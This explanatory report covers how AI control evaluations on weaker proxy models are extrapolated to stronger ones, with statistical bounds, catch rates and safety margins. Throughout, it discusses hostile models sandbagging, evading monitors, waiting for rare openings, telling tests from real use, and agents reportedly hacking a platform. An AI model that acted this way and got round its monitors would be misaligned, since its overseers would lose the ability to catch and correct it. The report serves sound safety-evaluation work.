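# Extrapolating AI control evaluations from weaker models to stronger ones, and the safety margins this needs

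## What is a control evaluation, and why is it run on a weaker model?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. The safeguards may include monitoring of the model's actions, restrictions on what it can access, and human review of its work. A red team (people or models playing the adversary) gets the model to attack while the safeguards operate as they would in real use. The evaluators then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in the harm the safeguards should prevent.

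Developers want control evaluations for models that may be able to do real damage and whose aims nobody can verify. Often they cannot yet test the model they most need to test, or cannot test it well. They then run the evaluation on a weaker model, the proxy model. The difficult step is using the result to draw a conclusion about the stronger model, the target model.

### Control, capability and alignment

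A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do harm. The evaluators remove the safeguards and help the model do its best, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on the task), and the reassuring result is that it still fails. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to do harm. The evaluators give it opportunities and watch whether it takes them without being told to. In a control evaluation, the evaluators make the model try to do harm, and the reassuring result is that its attempts fail.

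Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, built a framework on this distinction. If a model could develop a weapon of mass destruction given unrestricted internet access, a developer can't make what they call an inability argument for it, but could still make a control argument by showing that monitoring would stop the attempt. A trustworthiness argument would claim that the model behaves as intended even though it could do otherwise. They expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control once models become too capable for that, and later on trustworthiness. Control therefore matters most once developers can't rule out that a model is able to do harm, and until they can show that it behaves well.

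Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the difference as a formula in 2024, in a set of hypothetical sketches that it labelled as neither official policy nor prediction:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

Here P(misaligned) is the probability that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and P(catastrophe | misaligned) is the probability of a catastrophe if it does. Control puts an upper limit on P(catastrophe | misaligned) without estimating P(misaligned). If that limit is 1 percent, the product of the two is also at most 1 percent, even if the model is certainly misaligned, because P(misaligned) cannot exceed 1.

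As Anthropic points out, this caution might force a developer to delay a model because its monitoring is too inaccurate, even with almost no evidence that the model is a threat. The protection also works only while the safeguards are in place, so someone who stole the model would get its abilities without the monitoring.

### How the result enters a safety case

An attack success rate can justify deployment only as part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody must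 first decide how much risk is acceptable. A control-based safety case relies on the safeguards holding even if the model is misaligned.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part people most easily leave out.

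In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 300 statistically independent trials with a proxy model. In each trial, the red team has the proxy attempt a specified harm with monitoring, restricted access and human review all in place. The harm occurs in 3 trials. The developer now wants to deploy a stronger successor to the proxy under the same safeguards.

The evidence is an observed attack success rate of 1 percent, or 3 in 300. The claim is that the successor, in real use, will cause the harm with no more than an acceptable probability. The evidence and the claim concern different models in different settings, so the link between them has to be argued. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety framework for attaching evidence directly to a claim without any reasoning to connect them. Citing the 1 percent rate alone as support for deploying the successor would repeat that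 mistake.

They also object more broadly that much of the AI literature relies on the developer having found nothing wrong at release. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and the fact that test planes do not crash is only one part of the case for their safety. This objection partly applies to control evaluations. A control evaluation tests protections that the developer designed in advance, but we learn little from a good score about how the model came to need them.

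Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over an entire deployment window, the period for which the developer has approval to run the system. If the harm in the 300 trials were a catastrophe, the proxy would exceed that limit in a single attempt, because a 1 percent risk is about ten times what is permitted. For a lesser harm the developer may tolerate more risk, so whether 1 percent is acceptable would be open to debate.

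### Why the test uses a weaker model

The simplest reason to use a weaker model is that the stronger one does not exist yet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August of that year the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) on hold, and used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behaviour and validate its safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. In December, the company's leaders proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια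 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Rules like these make proxies hard to avoid, because evidence that is due before the stronger model exists has to come from the models available at the time.

Control evaluations are also run on weaker models because testing stronger ones is more dangerous. The evaluation asks the model to attack, and if the safeguards fail, only the test environment can keep the attack from reaching the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone (confining a model to an isolated computing environment) to contain highly capable models. OpenAI does recommend using checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from frontier training runs to attack one's own containment, but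 "subject to a safety analysis", according to the guidelines quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A test with a dangerous model therefore needs its own safety argument before it can start, and that argument is easier to make for a weaker model.

Some developers test with their strongest models. OpenAI, for example, says that teams of these models continuously try to reach the live internet and escape their security boundaries. This is clearly better evidence than a test with a much older model, but today's strongest model is still only a proxy for the next one.

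Cost is another reason to use a weaker model. Anthropic warns that one way of making a control case may require a very large number of simulated deployment situations to reach a good enough bound, and that these simulations are expensive. Using a weaker model doesn't make them cheaper to build, but each trial is likely to cost less to run, and a developer that keeps adjusting its safeguards will want to repeat the trials after every change.

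The last reason to use a weaker model is that a more capable one might underperform on purpose. If it recognised the test, it could hold back its attacks, and the safeguards would look stronger than they are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the capabilities OpenAI wants to research because they could pose risks of severe harm. A weaker model is less likely to sandbag successfully, so its results may be more trustworthy in this one respect. Anthropic suggests running the same evaluation on models of several sizes and treating a sudden drop in performance at a larger size as a warning sign.

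Weaker models also serve as monitors in these evaluations. In Anthropic's control sketch, a model that developers consider too weak to scheme checks the stronger model's outputs. This monitor is one of the safeguards, unlike the proxy, which stands in for the adversary.

It can be reasonable to use evidence about one model to assess another. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers relaxes some publication duties for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that demonstrates the safety of its largest model and applies similar mitigations to a smaller model in the same family. A proxy evaluation works in the other direction, using evidence from a weaker model to support a claim about a stronger one.

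### Four inferences between the test and the claim

To get from 3 in 300 to a conclusion about the successor, the developer has to make four inferences:

1. from the sample of trials to the proxy's true attack success rate;
2. from the red team's effort to the proxy's full ability;
3. from the proxy's ability to the target's;
4. from the test setting to real use.

Sampling error can make the safeguards look more or less effective than they are. The other errors usually make them look more effective, so there is no reason to expect those errors to cancel out.

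The true attack success rate is the share of trials in which the proxy would succeed over an unlimited number of trials of the same kind, and it could be above or below the 1 percent observed in the sample. A proxy with a true rate of 2 percent would still produce three or fewer successes in 300 trials about 15 percent of the time, so a careful developer uses an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. A weakness that lets through one attack in a thousand will not appear in about 74 percent of samples of this size, but it may well appear in a long deployment. Clymer and colleagues call the rare inputs that cause such failures black swans.

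Chance errors also start to favour a good score if the developer keeps repairing the safeguards and retesting until the score looks good. Anthropic raises this concern about a game in which the defenders lose a round, improve their procedures and win every round after that. They may have become safer or just adapted to the particular attackers they practised against.

A successful attack by the red team proves that the proxy can succeed, but a failed one proves much less, because a better prompt, more training or better supporting software might have made it work. The difference between what evaluators get a model to do and what it can do is called the elicitation gap, and it normally makes the measured success rate too low. Clymer and colleagues accept that no red team will think of every strategy, and ask that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the adversaries it stands in for. That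 standard is sensible, but hard for the evaluators themselves to check. Anthropic's sketch describes eliciting the attacker's best performance as an especially challenging problem.

If human experts give the proxy plans it could never have devised, the rate instead overstates what the proxy could do alone. This may be acceptable when the evaluation is meant to assess a stronger successor.

With the safeguards held fixed, a more capable adversary should succeed at least as often as a weaker one, and probably more often, so the proxy's success rate is likely to understate the stronger model's, though it is harder to say by how much. Lee and colleagues note that model behaviour can change qualitatively with scale, in which case the stronger model may find a kind of attack that the proxy never attempted. OpenAI gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as its reason for doubting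 that AI safety cases can soon match the rigour of those in aviation. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It depends on the model as well as the monitor, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out.

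However, an attack success rate depends on the defence as well as the attacker, and the defence can improve too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, which would let safeguards improve along with the systems they contain. A successor could then be no harder to contain than its predecessor. The developer in the example plans to keep the same safeguards, so it would not benefit from such improvements.

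**Real use.** The trials took place in constructed situations, and real work is longer and more varied. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed novel failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI had paused access. Those were not control evaluations, and nobody had told the model to attack, so the case shows only that test settings miss things. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it matches real deployment in the mix of tasks and the length of runs. This is difficult to do. Anthropic doubts that anyone can build a sufficient variety of realistic situations by hand, and it found no satisfactory way to check whether a model could tell simulated situations from real ones.

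The 1 percent is also only a rate per attempt, while the claim concerns a whole deployment. At 1 percent each, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 63 percent of the time. Whether the successor would get a hundred attempts depends on how soon monitoring or human review catches a failed one and what the developer does then, and the figure of 3 in 300 measures neither. The trials assume an attack every time, but the deployed model may never attack, which would make the actual risk lower. A control-based safety case cannot rely on that possibility, because it has to hold even if the model is misaligned.

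## How is a measured attack success rate turned into a conservative bound?

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which sets out a control argument for models that might manipulate people, says that such an argument needs an upper bound on the probability of a successful attack in deployment. To derive that bound from a result such as 3 successes in 300 trials, the developer has to correct for the sample size, for the number of attempts a deployed model gets, and for the successor being stronger than the proxy that was tested. Statistical methods can give the correction for sample size almost exactly, but the correction for a stronger model is much closer to guesswork and may well be larger.

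### The upper bound on 3 in 300

The upper bound on the proxy's attack success rate is the highest true rate at which a result as good as 3 successes in 300 trials would still be plausible, which usually means having at least a 5 percent chance. At a true rate of about 2.6 percent, 300 independent trials would produce three or fewer successes 5 percent of the time, and at any higher rate they would do so less often. So the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound is about 2.6 percent.

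The 95 percent confidence level means that a developer who always set bounds this way would set them too low at most one time in twenty. That may be too often for a severe harm. Using 99 percent confidence instead would raise the bound to about 3.3 percent.

If a proxy never succeeds in n trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This is because a proxy with true rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. For 300 trials the bound is about 1 percent, so even zero successes would not support a claim that the true rate is below 1 percent.

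| Successes | Trials | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

More trials bring the bound closer to the estimate, but slowly. Running ten times as many lowers the bound from 2.6 percent to 1.4 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that laboratories could publish such bounds at no extra cost, since they already have the numbers.

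Comparing two rates takes far more data than bounding one. Kaur calculates that if revised safeguards halve a 1 percent attack success rate, the developer needs about 3,700 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With 300 trials of each, a drop from three successes to one could easily be due to chance.

### Trials that resemble each other

These bounds assume that the trials are independent, but red teams usually write a few dozen scenarios and run variations on each. If one variation fails, the others from the same scenario probably fail too, so 300 such trials contain less information than 300 unrelated ones.

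Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of trials in a group and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4, and the equivalent number falls to about 88. Kaur treats these reduced numbers only as a rough guide. For the bound itself, she recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

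In an extreme case, the red team runs 100 scenarios three times each, and every repeat ends like the first run. If all three successes come from a single scenario, the evidence amounts to one success in 100, and the upper bound is 4.7 percent instead of 2.6 percent.

The problem is worse for a red team that learns as it goes, as a good one should. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each informed by the last, as a single trial. For a second independent trial, someone else has to start without knowing what the first expert learned. If the 300 attempts came from six such campaigns, the sample size is six. Even if all six failed, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds would be 39 percent.

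Developers don't always report enough for a reader to make this correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card (a published summary of test results) for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. A reader can work out a range for the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful response, 0.33 to 3.09 percent. The share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users, is unknown.

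### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose the developer improves the safeguards, runs the evaluation again and sees no successes. Kaur measures how reassuring this is by comparing two hypotheses: that the true rate is some unacceptable value p, or that it is half of that, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For n independent trials without a success, it is

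[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds that the rate is unacceptable, and a ratio near 1 barely changes them. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that any single result could shift those odds, given the number of trials the developer can run. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise this ceiling.

Kaur calculated the strength of the evidence from 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts. The table gives this strength in bits and lists which hypothesis each result favours. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds.

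| Unacceptable rate | No harm in 520 trials | One harm in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits, acceptable | 2.77 bits, acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits, acceptable | 0.88 bits, acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits, acceptable | 0.63 bits, unacceptable |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits, acceptable | 0.96 bits, unacceptable |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits, acceptable | 0.996 bits, unacceptable |

Running 520 trials without a successful attack is strong evidence against an attack success rate of 1 percent, because it cuts the odds of that rate about fourteenfold. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01 percent, because 520 trials would nearly always come out clean even if that were the true rate.

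At 0.5 and 1 percent, both a clean result and a single failure favour the acceptable rate. A system with a 1 percent rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so even one failure is fewer than expected. Kaur says the clean result outweighs a single failure at these higher rates, which is correct in bits but easy to misread as meaning that the single failure favours the higher rate.

Because of this ceiling, a clean result from even 100,000 trials cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014 percent. The reduction a developer needs depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a clean result to cut the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 trials if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, 9,204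 if it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

Improving the red team is a more efficient way to get evidence than running more trials. A red team's quality here depends on how much more often it succeeds against an unsafe system than against a safe one, not on its attack success rate alone. If it beats unsafe systems with probability q₁ and safe ones with probability q₀, each independent failed attack gives |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits of evidence for safety.

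Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a red team beats unsafe systems 90 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent of the time, a single failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 clean trials at a rate of 0.1 percent. If it beats safe systems 85 percent of the time instead, a failure provides only 0.58 bits. This could happen in a control evaluation if the red team received passwords that no deployed model would have. It would defeat good and bad safeguards alike, so a rare failure would be only weak evidence that the safeguard was good.

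We therefore cannot judge from an attack success rate alone how much to trust the red team's failures. To estimate q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. In a control evaluation, the developer could instead plant a known flaw in the safeguards and see how often the red team finds it. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be safe. Where no estimate is possible, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which errs on the side of caution by making the evidence look weaker than it is.

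### From one attempt to a whole deployment

At the 2.6 percent bound, a hundred independent attempts would have a 93 percent chance of at least one success. But a developer that catches the model attacking can shut it down.

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and c the probability that monitoring catches the attempt in time and the developer stops the model for good. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the model can try again. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability p, on the second with probability (1 − p − c)p, on the third with probability (1 − p − c)²p, and so on. These terms add up to

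p / (p + c)

which is the probability that the model succeeds before the developer stops it, however many attempts it makes. With p = 2.6 percent and c = 50 percent, the result is 4.9 percent. That is far better than 93 percent, and all of the improvement comes from c. If c were zero, a model that kept trying would eventually succeed.

The developer should therefore record the attacks its monitoring caught as carefully as those that succeeded, and should also put a lower confidence bound on the catch rate, c. If monitoring caught 150 of the 300 attempts, the 95 percent lower bound on c is about 45 percent, and the deployment risk rises to 5.5 percent. Since either bound could be wrong, the developer can claim only 90 percent confidence in the 5.5 percent figure.

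A 5 percent risk is far too high for a catastrophe. If c is 50 percent, p could be no more than about 0.05 percent to meet the example limit of 0.1 percent from Clymer and colleagues. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 6,000 independent trials without a success to show this.

A c of 50 percent is only meaningful if "stops the model for good" means that one confirmed attack halts the whole deployment. Developers run many copies of a model at once. If they shut down only the copy that monitoring caught, the others can keep attacking, and the chance that one succeeds approaches certainty over enough attempts.

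### Rare openings

So far we have assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a measured rate of 1 percent could also mean that the attack always succeeds in one situation in a hundred and never in the others. An attacker that can recognise the easy situations will wait for them. It may then never make the failed attempts that monitoring depends on, and p/(p + c) will greatly underestimate the risk.

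Against such an attacker, the developer needs to know how bad the worst situations in a long deployment will be, including ones too rare to appear in the evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses a similar problem. It develops a method for predicting, from a few hundred test queries, whether any of many thousands of queries would get harmful output from a model.

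Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce the harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. They converted each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), which spreads out the very small values. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted such a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed and converted it back into a probability.

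They tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make dangerous substances, and forecast for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all their settings. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 percent of the time.

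The average error is less encouraging, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least three and a half orders on average. The choice of curve also matters. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a set probability of harm, their method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the bell curve by a factor of thousands. The ten highest scores in a sample aren't always enough to tell which curve is right.

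The method might be useful in a control evaluation. The developer could run the same attack many times in each of several hundred situations, estimate the chance of success in each, and extrapolate the trend to the number of situations in a deployment. This would take more runs than testing each situation once, but it would give a forecast for an attacker that waits for a good opportunity. It would also help distinguish a proxy that has a small chance of success in every situation from one that is nearly certain to succeed in a few.

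The forecast would still be about the proxy. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, keeping the model and the kind of query the same, and they studied attackers who do not adapt. In one experiment, they did compare two attackers, using forecasts to choose between a cheap model and a more expensive one for writing harmful queries. They chose the better model 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent when the difference was large. But they needed test queries from both models, and a developer who has not yet built the successor model has samples from only one.

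### Allowing for a stronger successor

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* requires the red team's proxy for the model in the safety case to attack at least as competently as that model. A weaker proxy meets this condition only if the red team's own skill makes up the difference. The same framework allows a developer to rely on a safety margin where conditions might change between evaluation and deployment, and a margin is also the obvious way to cover a stronger model.

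The safety margin could be a constant added to the proxy's rate, a factor that multiplies the rate, or a factor that multiplies the odds. The odds are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying them by k turns p into kp/(1 − p + kp), which never exceeds 100 percent. The table uses a factor of six for illustration. The added constant is 13 percentage points, chosen to give the same result as multiplying the rate by six when the proxy's rate is 2.6 percent.

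| Bound for the proxy | Add 13 points | Multiply rate by 6 | Multiply odds by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 2.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 23% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 43% | 180% | 72% |

When successes are rare, multiplying the rate and multiplying the odds give nearly the same result. At higher rates, multiplying the rate can give an impossible result. For example, multiplying a 30 percent rate by six gives 180 percent, while multiplying its odds by six gives a rate of 72 percent, which is at least possible.

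Adding a constant may be the right way to allow for new kinds of attack. Multiplying the odds assumes that the successor uses roughly the same attacks as the proxy and carries them out better. If the proxy's attacks rarely work, multiplying their odds of success by six still gives a small number. But the successor might find an attack that the proxy did not, and the chance of that has little to do with how often the proxy succeeded. An added constant covers this case because it leaves a substantial estimated risk even when none of the proxy's attacks succeeded. A developer worried about both better execution and new attacks could multiply the odds and then add a constant.

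Whichever form the developer chooses, it should start from the upper bound, not the observed rate. Otherwise, if a proxy had no successes in 300 trials, multiplying its observed rate would give a risk of zero.

A stronger attacker may also be harder to catch, so the margin has to apply to c as well. Raising p from 2.6 to 13.8 percent while c stays at 50 percent increases the deployment risk from 4.9 to 21.6 percent. If c also falls to 25 percent, the risk is 35.6 percent. Dividing the odds of catching an attack by six, to match the treatment of p, lowers c to 14.3 percent and raises the risk to 49 percent.

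Margins that look moderate for each quantity have together made the final risk ten times as high. The odds of the model succeeding before the developer stops it are p/c, so an increase in p multiplies the effect of a decrease in c. A developer that adjusts only the attack success rate will miss much of the effect of a stronger model, especially if its safeguards depend on catching attacks early.

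### Where would the factor come from?

The result of the last calculation depends entirely on the factor of six, for which there is no evidence. It could as easily have been two or fifty. Toxicologists and aircraft engineers also use fixed factors to cover what they cannot test directly, and people often cite them as models for other fields, so it helps to see how they chose their numbers.

Toxicologists face a similar extrapolation problem when they use animal tests to set a safe dose of a chemical for people. They usually take the highest dose that caused no observable harm in the animals and divide it by 100. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to a proposal by Lehman and Fitzhugh, which an international committee on food additives adopted in 1958. Toxicologists now interpret the 100 as a factor of ten for the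 difference between animals and humans, multiplied by another ten for the differences between people.

Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, report that Lehman and Fitzhugh chose the uncertainty factor of 100 arbitrarily, and that the division into two tens appeared only in the 1970s or early 1980s. When a toxicologist later split each ten into smaller factors, he chose values that would multiply to 100, partly to avoid re-evaluating every chemical. Martin and colleagues conclude that 100 is an adequate margin and never represented the worst case.

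Toxicologists do have data to check the number against. Martin and colleagues collected many comparisons between species. For 61 cancer drugs, one study compared the dose that killed a tenth of the animals with the highest dose patients could tolerate. The animal dose was more than ten times the human one for 37 percent of the drugs in mice, 19 percent in rats and 3 percent in dogs. In another set of 190 chemicals, mice and rats typically differed by a factor of 2.4, but for a fifth of the chemicals the factor was above ten.

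Martin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are limited, because cancer drugs are not typical chemicals and the patients were seriously ill. The comparisons still show roughly how often a factor of ten is too small, and in which species. Bennekou and colleagues, writing for the European Food Safety Authority, keep the factor of 100 as a default but recommend that an international expert group examine its scientific basis. They also want assessors to replace any default with measurements of the specific chemical where good ones exist.

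They recommend a factor of two for extrapolating from a short animal study to long-term exposure, which several large reviews of paired studies support. They do not allow it for chemicals that build up in the body, because these can become more harmful over time in a way that most of the chemicals in those reviews did not. Likewise, a factor for AI models that is based on models that attack in similar ways would not cover a successor that attacks in a new way.

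The best-known safety factor in aircraft design also has a loose origin. American rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the limit load, the greatest load designers expect in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, found no single source for the figure. The U.S. Air Corps adopted it in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Engineers had noticed that aircraft built to about that standard were flying safely, and kept the number as evidence accumulated.

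Over decades of flying, very rare events also showed engineers what forces the safety margin could and could not cover. In 1966, a British airliner broke up near Mount Fuji after flying into turbulence that far exceeded its design limit. In 1985, a China Airlines jumbo jet fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces reaching 5 g, and landed safely.

Zipay and colleagues are particularly concerned that engineers expect the factor of 1.5 to cover too much. It allows for unexpectedly high loads, the bending they cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. It does not allow for mistakes in the analysis, poor design or manufacturing errors. Engineers account for variation in material strength separately, using statistics, and apply the factor on top.

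A developer should keep its corrections separate. The confidence bound accounts for the small number of trials, and the factor for a stronger model should account only for that model's extra ability. If the same factor also has to cover a weak red team or an unrealistic test, those problems may use up the whole margin and leave none for the extra ability.

Some engineers would prefer to replace fixed factors with calculated ones. In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju describe a method that starts from the distributions of loads and strengths. Failures occur where the two overlap, when a high load meets a weak part, and engineers calibrate the factors against that overlap. A factor for AI control should ideally be grounded in the same way, which requires many measurements of both quantities.

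No comparable data exist for AI models that adapt. A developer could run the same evaluation on two successive models and compare the attack success rates, but that would give it one ratio, whereas toxicologists have hundreds. Regulators can require a safety margin, as the European Union's Code of Practice does, but that doesn't provide the missing data.

More data would only partly solve the problem. The loads and ratios that engineers and toxicologists measured in the past remain a reasonable guide to the future because wind and chemicals do not adapt to safety measures. An adversarial model, however, chooses its attack in response to the safeguards. When the developer strengthens one safeguard, the model's best strategy may shift to attacking another, and ratios measured against the old safeguards may no longer apply.

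The developer can work out how large the factor could be before the deployment became unacceptable, without claiming to know its actual value. Suppose the harm is a lesser one and the developer accepts a 10 percent chance of it over the whole deployment. With c at 50 percent, p could rise to 5.6 percent before the risk reached that limit. Given a bound of 2.6 percent for the proxy, the successor's odds of success could be up to 2.2 times the proxy's. If the successor also halved the catch rate to 25 percent, the permitted factor would fall to 1.07, so the successor could be only slightly better at attacking than the proxy.

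## When is a worst-case assumption better than a numerical margin?

With a worst-case assumption, a developer sets an uncertain number to the least favourable value that the evidence has not ruled out, instead of inflating it by a safety margin. Choosing a margin requires some idea of how much stronger the successor will be, and almost no data exist on that. A worst-case assumption doesn't need that estimate, but it can be so pessimistic that no deployment would ever pass.

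Some unknowns can't be given a numerical margin. For example, a model either knows how its monitoring works or it doesn't, so there is no number to multiply by a safety factor. The developer can only assume that the model knows or that it doesn't.

### The main assumptions

**The model intends harm.** Every control evaluation assumes this, but the developer still has to decide how a hostile model would behave. A model that waits for a good opening is more dangerous than one that attacks constantly and soon gets caught, so the developer should assume the model attacks when it has the best chance of success.

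**The model knows the safeguards.** In Anthropic's control sketch, the developers tell the red team the whole protocol. In another sketch, the safeguard reads the model's internal activity. The red team knows the method but not which internal signals the developers watch, because the developers believe an early model of this kind could not see those signals directly. A developer therefore has to argue where the model's knowledge stops. That can be hard because, as Anthropic points out, a blog post in the training data might explain exactly how to tell a test from real use.

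One worst-case assumption is that the model has every dangerous ability the developer can't rule out. The developer then responds to each of these abilities as if it had been proven present. Anthropic's 2024 sketches start from this assumption.

**The safeguards fail together.** Developers usually rely on several safeguards. The worst-case assumption is that an attack that gets past one will get past the others too, in which case multiplying their miss rates would understate the risk.

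### How much protection a second safeguard adds

Suppose one safeguard misses 5 percent of attempts, another misses 10 percent, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent of attempts. If every attempt that beats the better safeguard also beats the other, both miss 5 percent. The joint rate can't be higher than that, because an attempt that beats both has to beat the better one. For miss rates a and b,

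P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

The worst-case miss rate is ten times the rate calculated by assuming the safeguards fail independently, and the second safeguard does not lower it. A third would lower it only if it missed fewer than 5 percent of attempts by itself.

Even a small overlap in what two safeguards miss greatly increases how often both fail. If 2 percent of attempts always get past both safeguards, and failures are otherwise independent, both miss about 2.2 percent of attempts, more than four times the rate if all failures were independent.

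Engineers call it a common cause failure when a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Safety Justification Frameworks* that software defects can cause such failures and defeat systems that rely on redundancy. Two AI monitors built from the same underlying model could easily miss the same attacks. A hostile model that knew about both monitors would also look for attacks that beat both, so independent failure is an especially poor assumption in a control evaluation.

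The developer doesn't need the assumption for the proxy if it tests all the safeguards together, as in the 300 trials, because the observed rate then includes whatever overlap the proxy managed to exploit. The assumption is still useful if the developer tested the safeguards separately, or if the successor might find an overlap that the proxy missed. But it covers only the overlap, and a stronger model may also beat each safeguard more often than the 5 and 10 percent rates measured with the proxy's attacks.

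### Setting one step to certainty

Serious harm usually takes several steps. Suppose the model has to recognise an opportunity (20 percent), get the access it needs (10 percent), evade monitoring (5 percent) and finish before a human reviews its work (50 percent). Each figure is the chance that the model completes that step after completing the earlier ones. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.05 percent.

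If the developer has no idea how good the successor will be at getting access, it can assume a 100 percent chance of success at that step. The overall risk estimate then rises to 0.5 percent and stays there however skilled the successor is at getting access. Multiplying the odds of success at that step by six would instead give 0.2 percent, but that estimate is safe only if the successor doesn't increase those odds by more than a factor of six.

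If the model has probability q of completing a step, assuming it always succeeds multiplies the estimated risk by 1/q. This raises the estimate only slightly if the model would probably have managed the step anyway, but by a lot if the step was providing most of the protection.

| Steps set to certainty | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Access | 0.5% |
| Access and opportunity | 2.5% |
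| Access, opportunity and human review | 5% |
| All four | 100% |

After three such assumptions, the case depends entirely on the monitoring. The figures for the remaining steps may also need revising, because a model clever enough to get access every time may be better than the proxy at evading monitoring, in which case 5 percent is too low.
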